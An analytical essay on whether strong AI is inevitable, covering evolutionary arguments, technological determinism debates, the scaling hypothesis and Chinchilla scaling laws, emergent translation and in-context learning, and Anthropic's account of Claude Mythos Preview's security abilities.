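Brooks used aircraft to show how long engineers can take to catch up with birds. Moravec drew the opposite lesson, that birds, bats and insects proved flight was possible before people mastered it, and that human brains prove the same about intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers has made a similar argument. Shulman and Bostrom set out one version roughly as follows:

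1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, then producing it wasn't very hard for evolution.
3. If it wasn't very hard for evolution, it isn't extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it isn't extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before long.
5. So engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long.

They mainly question step 2. Suppose that intelligence is so hard to evolve that only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life ever produces it. The intelligent inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had succeeded there, because the other planets have nobody to observe the failure. We therefore can't judge how hard intelligence is to evolve from the fact that it evolved on Earth.

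How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about what we can infer from our own existence. On one approach, the Self-Indication Assumption, we should favour theories on which more observers exist, other things being equal. There would be vastly more observers like us if intelligence evolved easily, so our existence alone would be overwhelming evidence that it does. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to settling a question about biology with almost no biological evidence.

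The main alternative, the Self-Sampling Assumption, is to reason as if we were a random pick from all the observers there are. Every observer lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so our existence is no evidence of how hard that was, and we need evidence from things that didn't have to happen for us to be here, such as the evolution of clever octopuses. Their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants became clever along separate lines too. That makes it less likely that these abilities were the hard part. But nervous systems evolved only once, before those lines split, and no other surviving animal has reached human level, so the evolution of nervous systems or the later step to human-level intelligence could still have required extraordinary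 luck.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary argument holds against the objection wholly or in part, depending on which approach is right. This means evolution should make us somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible, but we can't use it to predict how soon it will arrive.

Shulman and Bostrom are less encouraging about copying evolution directly. Simulating a billion years of all the world's nervous systems in one year would take a computer that performs between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations per second. Even a century of hardware progress at the rate when they wrote wouldn't produce one. Engineers could skip a lot of evolution's wasted effort, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether this would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

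Evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence without anyone intending it, so arrival by accident is possible in principle. But a prediction about what engineers will do depends on step 4, which Shulman and Bostrom grant without discussion. Many things that aren't extremely hard never get done, because nobody wants them enough or because someone with authority forbids them. Using the evolutionary argument to show that strong AI is inevitable therefore requires a separate argument about incentives.

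### The completion conjecture

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is more sweeping. According to EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, it is the hypothesis that people will eventually obtain every technological capability the laws of physics allow, provided that scientific and technological development continues. If the conjecture is true, somebody will eventually build strong AI as long as research continues and physics allows strong AI, which human brains make fairly plausible.

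In the claim that strong AI will eventually arrive whatever anyone chooses, "eventually" could mean 2030 or the year 5000, and a delay of three thousand years would satisfy most people who want to prevent strong AI. The claim is also very hard to test, because if strong AI hasn't arrived by a given date, it could still arrive later.

The conjecture predicts nothing if all research stops, but people who want to prevent strong AI usually want to stop one line of work and let the rest of science carry on. The conjecture applies to that case only if no single field can stay closed forever while its neighbours stay open. That may well be true, given how much fields borrow from one another, but it is most of what the two sides disagree about.

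Bostrom still thought choices mattered. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of his book *Superintelligence*, quotes his principle that society should "retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies" and speed up protective ones. Brundage found the principle hard to disagree with but complained that Bostrom said little about how to apply it. The principle is compatible with the conjecture, which leaves the order and timing of inventions open.

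### Mechanize and the fixed order of inventions

The founders of Mechanize, a company whose stated aim is the full automation of the economy, deny that the order is open. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water gets to the bottom. Their case comes to this:

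1. Every technology depends on earlier ones, so societies develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order.
2. Once the prerequisites for a technology exist, somebody soon invents it.
3. Nobody can suppress a technology for good if it offers a quick, overwhelming economic or military advantage and has no close substitute.
4. AI that replaces human workers entirely will offer such an advantage.
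5. So somebody will build it, whatever any of us decides.

Their main evidence for the first two steps is simultaneous invention. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain both ran jet engines in the spring of 1937. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that such multiple discoveries were normal in science and that single ones needed explaining. Barnett and colleagues argue that AI fits this pattern, because they estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it.

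These cases are good evidence that no particular inventor matters very much. Without Hall, we would still have cheap aluminium. But the rival inventors lived in industrial societies with patent offices, ready customers and much the same science, so we can learn little from these cases about what happens when a whole society, or several acting together, would rather not have the invention.

As evidence that technology arrives whatever anyone chooses, Barnett and colleagues cite societies that developed apart. The Aztecs and the Spanish had no contact for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. Luke Drago disagrees in *Technocalvinism*. (He co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to work on behalf of individual people, so each side of this argument is also describing its own product.) He points out that the Aztecs knew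 about wheels and put them on children's toys, but never used them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable draught animals, but Drago replies that people can push carts, and that the Incas had llamas and loaded cargo on the animals' backs. He also mentions Roman concrete, which people forgot how to make for nearly two thousand years, and an ancient Greek mechanical computer that nobody matched until at least the fourteenth century.

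These examples refute the second step as a general rule. They count less against the narrower claim about overwhelming advantages, and Drago complains that his opponents move from one claim to the other. He also thinks the narrower claim is unfalsifiable. If people have held back a technology, a determinist can always say that it wasn't decisive, as Barnett and colleagues say of nuclear power, or that its benefits haven't had time to appear, as they say of human cloning. The warning is fair, but "unfalsifiable" is a bit strong, because we can often judge how useful a technology would be before we know whether anyone has managed to suppress it.

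Barnett and colleagues also appeal to biology. They say that vertebrates and octopuses evolved their camera-like eyes, which have nearly the same design, "completely independently". But Shulman and Bostrom note that all eyes use proteins called opsins, and some of the same regulatory genes, which were already present in a common ancestor. The same design therefore evolved twice partly because both lineages started with some of the same proteins and genes. Zimmerman (2026), writing in *Palladium*, accepts that technologies build on one another but repeats the biologist Jerry Coyne's objection that this kind of analogy fails to reflect how heavily real evolution depends on chance.

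Drago's best historical case is renewable energy. Governments and investors paid for solar and wind power before either was competitive because they disliked coal's effect on the climate, and production then drove the price down. He wants people to do the same for AI that assists workers, before AI that replaces them takes over the market. The example shows that people can speed up the development of a substitute, but not that the substitute will win. Barnett and colleagues give a reason to think it won't: a better vacuum cleaner still needs a person in every room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms by themselves.

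Drago replies that tools for individuals have more potential customers, so their makers can improve them faster. He admits that he can't guarantee success. In 2025 he could also point to how poor AI agents still were, but that argument is weaker now that OpenAI's agents log more working days than its researchers do. His proposals include giving people personal copies of powerful models, so strong AI might still arrive if he got what he wanted, though different people would own it.

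### Needing effort and being able to refuse it

Barnett and colleagues are determinists, but they do not deny that AI takes much work, as Brooks and Lanier stress. They say that the real choice is whether to "hasten this technological revolution ourselves, or to wait for others", and those others would have to do the work too. They also say that restrictions can delay a technology. But they argue that whoever does the work first stands to gain so much that the people able to do it can't all refuse for long, which is arrival by incentive in the sense described earlier.

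Drago thinks people who call strong AI inevitable contradict themselves by working so hard to build it. He compares them to Marx, who called revolution a law of history but wrote a pamphlet to start one. I don't think this is a contradiction, since a person can believe that a railway is coming and still want to build it sooner, or own it. But whether the railway comes in five years or fifty makes a large difference to the people living along the route, and Drago's account of AI's history suggests that delays could be long. Google published the transformer design when keeping it secret would have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a non-profit with donors who expected no return, and later released ChatGPT, which most of its staff didn't expect to succeed. Drago believes choices like these brought general AI decades closer. If so, different choices might have delayed it by decades, which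 is hard to reconcile with the claim that it follows soon after its prerequisites.

A more direct reply to Barnett and colleagues would name an input that somebody could withhold. Drago suggests talent, because very few people can advance the leading models and money can't quickly produce more of them. His example is a researcher who turned down a billion-dollar offer from Meta. The example weakens his argument, because Meta reportedly added another $500 million and the researcher accepted, so his refusal only raised the price.

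Allan Dafoe offers a better account of when determinism holds. He studied the question as an academic and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, so he too works for one of the competitors. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he says older writers such as Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul treated technology almost as if it had a will of its own. Later, the social constructivists studied particular inventions closely and found competing ideas and interests, many dead ends, and no reason why the bicycle had to look the way it does. Dafoe thinks they were answering a different question, and that they were wrong to dismiss patterns visible only over long periods. For thousands of years, societies have moved towards faster transport and greater energy use, including by adopting farming, which probably left many people worse off.

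He attributes such patterns to competition. He says a technology only opens a door, and military and economic competition "forces us through". If one group gains an advantage by adopting something, its rivals must adopt it too or lose resources to that group.

On this account, determinism should hold best where the advantage is large and the rivals are in contact, and better for the broad direction of technology than for its details or exact dates. I suspect the Aztecs could use wheels only on toys partly because no neighbour was using carts against them. AI developers are in close contact and expect the advantage to be enormous, so Dafoe's conditions look fairly well met. But people can sometimes limit competition by agreement, and whether they could do so here depends on how well they could check on one another.

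### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

Dafoe counts Moore's law among his large-scale patterns. The density of transistors on a chip has grown so steadily that people could predict it years ahead. A common explanation is that the industry used the forecast as a timetable. Chip designers, equipment makers and software companies all planned for the next generation to arrive on schedule, and a firm that fell behind could expect to lose customers. If that is right, the trend depended partly on people believing in it. But a single firm still couldn't opt out of the trend, so this explanation fits Dafoe's view better than it might seem to.

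Belief that strong AI is inevitable could work in a similar way. Drago calls it his opponents' most effective recruiting tactic, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. An engineer with doubts about automating everyone's work is more likely to join if she thinks somebody else will do it anyway. An investor who expects strong AI soon will pay for data centres that bring it closer.

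Other critics focus on who gains. Davis argues that talk of inevitable general AI presents the plans of companies and their wealthy owners as a natural process, and so hides the question of who asked for it. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the term itself, which she says was a marketing term from the start. She also endorses the view that AI is an ideology that shifts authority from individuals to centralised power. Dafoe answers such critics by arguing that people who want to change history need an accurate idea of where change will be difficult, or they will waste their effort.

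The money and staff that this forecast attracts make it a little more likely to come true, although whether a forecast is profitable usually has no bearing on whether it is true. I wouldn't put too much weight on this effect, because nuclear fusion, one of Brooks's examples of slow science, has also had plenty of confident forecasts, and there are still no fusion power stations.

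## The view that abilities grow out of scale without being designed

Brooks expected people to build strong AI by coming to understand intelligence one piece at a time. Barnett and colleagues think somebody will pay for the work, whatever it turns out to involve. A third group thinks it requires people to choose to train very large models and pay for the compute and data, but not to design the resulting abilities or even know beforehand what they will be.

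Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, calls this "creation without understanding". He admits that the phrase exaggerates a little, because people built neural networks deliberately. They also understand the single artificial neuron, which weights its inputs, adds them up and passes on a signal. But in practice nobody can predict from this what a very large network will be able to do. In the terms used earlier, the abilities are by-products of models that people built on purpose.

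### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known statement of the idea. Rich Sutton, a computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that can use ever more computation far outperform methods that rely on human knowledge.

The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 searched through enormous numbers of moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to give computers a human understanding of chess. Much the same happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical programs beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers stopped telling programs to look for edges and let networks learn what to look for.

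Sutton argues that human knowledge helps straight away, while a big fall in the price of computation takes slightly longer than a typical research project. Researchers therefore keep adding knowledge by hand, which makes their systems more complicated and less able to use later increases in computation. Moravec also relied on falling prices, but Sutton adds a claim about which methods benefit from them. Cyc would fit well in his list of examples.

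Sutton's lesson still leaves a role for design. People had to invent the search and learning methods, and he says researchers should keep building those in. Language models are also an awkward example of the lesson. He wanted machines that can discover as we do, "not which contain what we have discovered", but a model trained on human writing contains a great deal of it.

### The scaling hypothesis

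In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen (2020) applied a similar idea to language models. He was writing about GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI had just announced. It was 117 times larger than GPT-2, and he had expected the gains from size to fade before that point, but they continued. GPT-3 could also pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which nobody had designed it to do.

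He distinguished two versions of the hypothesis. On the strong version, once developers find a network design that works at any size, they need only train ever larger networks on varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on all of that data. On the weak version, which he attributed to DeepMind, scale matters a lot but researchers still have to find the right algorithm for each part of the mind, more or less as Brooks thought.

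Even the strong version requires somebody to take a risk. Branwen thought Google and DeepMind had the hardware, money and people to build something like GPT-3, but hadn't done so because they didn't believe in scaling. He quoted Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying the missing piece had been "conviction". This adds to the doubt Drago raised about whether a technology follows soon after its prerequisites, since several organisations had them and only one went ahead.

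But the risk is much smaller for whoever goes second. Branwen also quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought the one atomic secret worth keeping was that a bomb could be built at all. Branwen wrongly doubted that GPT-3 would set off an arms race. His follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), recalled that many readers had found GPT-3 disappointing and argued that the hypothesis had held up.

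### How predicting text could force a model to learn

It isn't obvious why guessing the next piece of text should produce anything like reasoning. Branwen explained it by following a model through training. He measured its error in bits per character. A model that guesses at random has an error of 8 bits, and each bit it saves halves the range it has to guess from. His figures are rough:

| What the model has learned | What this lets it predict | Remaining error |
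|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 8 bits |
| How common letters and spaces are | "e" is likelier than "z" | About 5 |
| Which words exist | The second half of a word | 3 to 4 |
| Which words occur together | "Washington" may turn up near "Jefferson" | Under 3 |
| How words form sentences | Who was president after whom | About 2 |
| How to stay consistent for a few sentences | "She", if Janelle is eating the ice cream | 1 to 2 |

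People score about 0.7. Getting the common patterns right reduces error the most, so the model learns them early. After that, it can improve only by getting harder things right, such as whether ice cream in a freezer will melt, or what each guest at a dinner party is plotting against the others. A writer had to know these things to produce the text, so a model that represents them will predict it slightly better.

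At first, a model memorises answers to sums rather than learning a general method of addition. Branwen estimated that a network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space the general method would take up, but the internet contains far more arithmetic than that. Past some point the general method takes less room than the memorised answers and gives better predictions, so training favours it.

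The argument's weak point is whether any real model gets that far. Branwen himself said the argument had always felt like a magic trick. Learning to reason this way might take more text than exists, or the model might use its capacity on more and more surface detail. *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that bigger models would get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning, and that little would come of it. That looks too pessimistic now that language models do a good deal of programming. But developers have also trained those models with reinforcement learning, so their success doesn't prove that prediction alone would have been enough.

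### The scaling law

The evidence that error keeps falling comes from scaling laws, which are fitted formulas relating a model's prediction error to its size, data and compute. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

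- $L$ is the loss, the model's average error per token at the end of pretraining. For each token, the error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next.
- $N$ and $D$ are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens.
- $E$ is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, since nobody can be sure which word a writer will choose.
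- $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra error that comes from having only $N$ parameters. $A$ sets its size and $\alpha$ how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
- $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra error that comes from training on only $D$ tokens, with $B$ and $\beta$ playing the same roles.

The published constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, they give

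$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7 \times 10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 \approx 1.937$$

With four times as many tokens, the last term falls to 0.1107 and the loss to about 1.884. The model's typical probability for the correct next token (strictly, the geometric mean) rises from 14.4% to 15.2%, while a perfect predictor would reach about 18%. This small gain takes four times as much compute. The middle term doesn't change, so a model of this size could never get below a loss of about 1.77, however many tokens it was trained on.

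Hoffmann and colleagues tested their results by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used as much compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. Developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used, partly because an earlier scaling law implied that most extra compute should go into size. Even people who believed in scaling had to find out how to divide compute between model size and text.

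The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots on a chart and refitted the formula. (Three of the four authors later founded Mechanize.) They found that rounding had distorted the constants and that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which the Chinchilla team confirmed. The corrected constants are $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $B = 2085.43$, $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $\beta = 0.3658$.

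The correction changes the best way to spend money. In this comparison, both larger options need four times Chinchilla's compute:

| Parameters and tokens | Loss, published constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| 70 billion, 5.6 trillion | 1.884 | 1.944 |
| 140 billion, 2.8 trillion | 1.890 | 1.940 |

With the published constants, a developer should put all the extra compute into more text, but with the corrected ones it is better to double both model size and training text, as Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended on other grounds. Their rule of thumb was about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this ratio is best only for reducing training loss on a fixed training budget. A developer with many users may prefer a smaller model trained on more text, because it costs less to run.

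The form of the law has lasted fairly well. *Skaling* (2026) found that it accounted for more than 99% of the variation in loss across a full grid of training runs. But when it was fitted to a more restricted set of runs and extrapolated a long way, its error was about six times that of a newer formula.

### What the law leaves out

The law predicts average error on text and has no term for arithmetic, deception or any other specific ability. An important ability may hardly affect the average. In Branwen's example, a model that always uses the right pronoun for Janelle, instead of guessing between "he" and "she", lowers its error by less than 0.02 bits per character, although any reader would notice the difference.

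In a comment under the post *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, Branwen suggested that the smooth curve is the sum of hundreds or thousands of jumpy ones. Each ability might improve suddenly, at its own time, and the jumps would average out. He offered this as a belief rather than a measurement, but Chinchilla's results show how uneven progress can be. Hoffmann and colleagues compared it with Gopher on exam questions in 57 subjects. Chinchilla averaged 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects, equally well in two, and worse in college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic.

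A developer can predict a training run's loss fairly accurately without knowing what the model will be able to do. Branwen said he didn't know what a model with a 30% lower loss than GPT-3 would learn, and that he knew of nobody who did.

### Sutskever and the age of research

Sutskever's conviction has weakened since then. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he says AI had an age of research from about 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and is now returning to research. Companies loved scaling because more compute and data reliably gave a better model, which made it a low-risk way to invest. But the supply of text is finite, and he doesn't believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

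His deeper objection is that models generalise much worse than people. He compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Most of us would expect the second to have the better career. He says models resemble the first student, which may be why they can pass hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one and later bring back the first.

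Krakauer and colleagues have a similar complaint. They suspect that language models are closer to a vast collection of calculators than to a mathematician. A calculator is better than a mathematician at arithmetic but can't detect that two of its functions are alike. A large enough collection might still count as strong AI, which depends only on what a system can do. But somebody would have to supply practice for each part, which is much more deliberate than the scaling hypothesis implies.

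One reply is that people aren't learning from so little, because evolution has already given them much of what they need. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He therefore thinks people must have a better way of learning. That seems right, but a model can learn less efficiently than a person and still end up more capable if developers can give it enough extra practice.

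Sutskever also has an interest here, because his company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion, much less than its largest rivals, and would benefit if ideas now mattered more than compute. He points out that the researchers who invented the transformer used no more than 64 chips in any one experiment, though he agrees that building the best possible system takes far more.

### LeCun and the wrong path

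Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks developers are scaling the wrong thing. He left Meta in late 2025 to start AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion to build "world models". According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), these models would learn from reality, predict what will happen next and choose actions based on the predicted results. He argues that language is comparatively easy to predict, while data from cameras and robots is much messier.

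LeCun's favourite evidence is that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, while no company has a car that can drive itself everywhere. But driving is a poor test of strong AI because it isn't intellectual work, and Sutskever's point about evolution and sight applies to it. LeCun has also been inconsistent about language models. In June 2026 he told an audience that better ones could be one way forward, though "kind of a slow way". In July, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he called them a dead end.

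If LeCun is right, that would hurt companies that have bet on language models, but it would do much less to undermine the general idea that abilities grow out of scale. World models would also learn by prediction, without anyone writing out the laws of physics for them. Branwen borrowed LeCun's own comparison of intelligence to a cake, in which learning without labelled examples makes up most of the cake and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. The two disagree mainly about whether text is good enough training data.

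### The reply from coding agents

People who believe in scaling can answer both men with the results of 2026, such as the research that OpenAI's coding agents now do. LeCun acknowledged to an audience in Seoul in October that models do well at programming and mathematics, according to 凤凰网's Chinese report *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). AI research involves a great deal of both, so even if strong AI needs an idea that language models lack, these models might help researchers find it sooner.

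These results are strong evidence against the claim that language models had nearly run out of room to improve. They are weaker evidence for the strong scaling hypothesis, because developers have changed the method as well as the scale. Sutskever told Patel that nobody had to think hard about what data to use for pretraining, because the answer was everything. For reinforcement learning, companies employ teams to produce training environments, and somebody has to decide what each one is for. To measure what scale contributes by itself, a developer would have to train a model of the same size without those environments and compare the two. If the environments account for most of the recent gains, developers are designing more of what their models can do than they were in 2020.

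## Whether models acquire abilities that nobody trained them for

People who think AI abilities can appear without anyone designing them sometimes cite an experiment in circuit design. Around the turn of the century, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell of the University of Sussex used a computerised version of natural selection to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular repeating signal. Their software tried random connections between transistors, kept the arrangements whose output was closest to the signal they wanted, and varied those. After many generations, the output was a steady wave.

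Bird and Layzell had set out to evolve an oscillator, but they couldn't find one anywhere in the circuit. According to How We Get To Next's *Superintelligence Now!*, they had evolved a radio receiver instead. The signal came from other computers in the room, whose internal clocks gave off faint radio waves, which the circuit's transistors amplified. Nobody had supplied an antenna, but the printed tracks on the circuit board worked as one.

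They intended the output but not the method. This happens easily when people select for results, because a score measures success without specifying how to achieve it. The experiment also took very little effort compared with training a modern AI model. But the circuit presumably worked only while the other computers were on.

How We Get To Next expected the first superintelligent machine to come from some sort of evolutionary software. Like people who use such software, developers of language models choose a score to improve and leave open how the program improves it, though they don't change the parameters at random. The question for the dispute about strong AI is whether this approach can produce a whole ability, useful in its own right, that nobody was trying to produce.

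### Translation and learning from the prompt

An early example came from GPT-2, which OpenAI described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019). It had 1.5 billion parameters and learned to predict the text of about 8 million web documents. OpenAI had filtered out pages that weren't in English, yet the model could translate a little. It scored 11.5 BLEU on a standard test from French into English, and 5 from English into French. BLEU measures how closely the wording matches a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

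This score was poor, since the best system that had learned without paired translations scored 33.5. But it surprised Radford and colleagues, who looked for an explanation. In the 40 gigabytes of text, they found about 10 megabytes of French that the filter had missed. They also found English pages that quoted a French phrase and then translated it.

GPT-3 was much better at translation. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues reported 21.2 BLEU from French into English when they gave the model no examples, and 39.2 when they put some example translations in the prompt. The examples didn't change the model's parameters; it picked up the task while reading the prompt. It could also do this with artificial puzzles. In one, Brown and colleagues inserted a random space or punctuation mark between the letters of a word and asked for the original word. The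 model solved about 8% of these with no examples and 67% with many. They thought such puzzles were unlikely to occur in the training text, though they couldn't be certain.

Learning from the prompt was only partly an accident. Radford and colleagues had speculated that a large enough language model would learn to carry out tasks described in its text, for much the same reason Branwen later gave. Brown and colleagues then trained GPT-3 partly to find out whether the ability improved with size. They were hoping for a general ability to pick up tasks, but they didn't choose the tasks or give the model practice at them, so the translation of French was a by-product.

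### Thirty million translations in PaLM's training text

An ability that nobody planned can still come from material in the training data. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) looked for the source of PaLM's ability to translate. PaLM is a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and nobody had deliberately included translation examples in its 780 billion tokens of training text or taken steps to exclude them.

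The search began with a program that labelled the language of each word and picked out passages containing both English and one of 44 other languages. These made up 1.4% of all passages. Many had nothing to do with translation. In a sample of 100 English-French passages, 24 had two unrelated texts that happened to share a web page. A second program therefore turned each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and matched sentences whose lists were similar. It found at least one translated sentence in 0.34% of all passages, and more than 30 million translation pairs. These figures are lower bounds, because the method missed single translated words and pairs that didn't involve English.

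An ordinary translation program trained only on 3.3 million of PaLM's French-English pairs scored 37.3 BLEU, close to the 38.1 scored by one trained on the same number of pairs from a standard professional collection. Lanier's complaint about unpaid translators presumably applies to many of PaLM's pairs.

To measure how much the pairs mattered, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller versions of PaLM from scratch and left out more of the foreign text each time, replacing it so that the total amount stayed the same. These are the average BLEU scores from French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, with no examples in the prompt:

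| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Without passages containing translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| Without any bilingual passages | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

The passages with translations made up only 0.5% of the training examples, but the smaller model lost more than half its score when trained without them. The larger model lost 1.8 points, or 3 points with five examples in the prompt. It could apparently learn most of its translation ability from separate text in each language and from weaker clues.

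Even the 8-billion-parameter model that was meant to learn from English alone could translate to some extent, partly because the language filter missed some text in other languages, as GPT-2's had. The ability was also limited to languages written in the Latin alphabet, which share many words and names with English.

Sceptics are right that the translations were in the training data, and these explain most of the ability in a small model but much less of it in a larger one. Briakou and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment at PaLM's full size, which would have been extremely expensive, so we don't know whether the effect nearly disappears there. The presence of translations in the data also doesn't mean that Google intended the ability, since it included them without knowing how many there were.

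The training text also affected which prompts worked best. Researchers usually asked for a French translation by writing "French:" after the English sentence. In PaLM's data, translations into many languages more often followed the language's own name, as in "Français:". Switching to that form raised the full model's average score for translating out of English by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. With the usual prompt, the model had often answered in the wrong language, so people who used it had underestimated what the model could do.

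### Which data produces learning from the prompt

Translation pairs can't explain how a model learns an unfamiliar task from a few examples. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) asked whether the general pattern of the data could. They trained a small transformer on pictures of about 1,600 handwritten characters from many alphabets, so they could control exactly what data it received.

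Each training sequence showed eight pictures of characters with their labels, then a ninth for the model to label. A model could get the label right by memorising which label went with which character, or by finding the same character among the eight and copying its label. The test for copying used two characters the model had never seen, with labels chosen afresh each time, so guessing between the two labels would be right half the time. The test for memory used a familiar character that didn't appear among the eight.

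Several properties of the data made a difference:

- In natural text, a rare name may turn up many times in one article and then not again for weeks. Chan and colleagues imitated this by showing the ninth picture's character three times among the eight. (They also showed another character three times, so that copying the commonest label wouldn't work.) The more sequences had this pattern, the better the model learned from the prompt and the less it memorised. Without it, the model only memorised.
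- With more kinds of character, learning from the prompt improved, presumably because memorising got harder.
- It also improved when the same character could have different labels, as a word can have different meanings, and when pictures of the same character varied more.

This left a puzzle, because language models can do both things. They remember facts and also learn from prompts. Chan and colleagues got both in one model by making a few characters very common and most of them rare. In natural language, the frequency of a word is roughly proportional to

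$$\frac{1}{r^{\alpha}}$$

where $r$ is the word's rank in a list from the most to the least common, and $\alpha$ is close to 1. The second most common word therefore appears about half as often as the first, and the hundredth about a hundredth as often. When the characters followed the same rule with $\alpha$ near 1, the model memorised the common ones and still learned new ones from the prompt.

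Learning from the prompt depended on the model's architecture as well as its data. Older recurrent networks of a similar size, which read a sequence one item at a time, never learned from the prompt when they trained on the same sequences. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in a similar set-up that the ability could appear and then fade during longer training, as the model came to rely on memorising instead.

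The networks in these experiments are small and only label characters, so they differ greatly from GPT-3. But the experiments make GPT-3's ability to learn from the prompt, which was a surprise in 2020, seem less mysterious. Human language happens to have the properties that favour this kind of learning, and OpenAI happened to be using a kind of network that could benefit from them. Anyone who knows this can now choose data to produce the ability on purpose rather than as a by-product.

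### What Anthropic says about Mythos

A more worrying case came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown security flaws in widely used software and turn them into working attacks. In one experiment, it produced a working attack 181 times, whereas the company's earlier model Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested Mythos Preview and found it an improvement on earlier models, though it added that such models had already been improving rapidly.

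In Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote: "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attributed the skills to "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and said that whatever makes a model better at repairing flaws also makes it better at exploiting them. *Claude Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's page about its early-access programme for selected organisations, likewise calls the model's strength in security "a direct result" of its broader ability with software.

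The word "explicitly" leaves open the possibility that Mythos Preview had some training in security, which Carlini and colleagues don't deny. Other documents suggest that Anthropic had been working on it for some time. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes the security skills of earlier models as "byproducts" of making useful assistants. But it also says that the company didn't want to rely only on general progress, so a small team had deliberately trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find and patch flaws in code. The team avoided training that clearly favours attackers, such as practice at advanced exploitation.

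Anthropic's *Research Engineer*, a job notice, also refers to a team for reinforcement learning in cybersecurity. The person hired would build training environments for defensive security and contribute to "production training runs". The notice doesn't mention Mythos, so we can't infer from it what that model was trained on, but it does show that Anthropic was treating security as something to train for.

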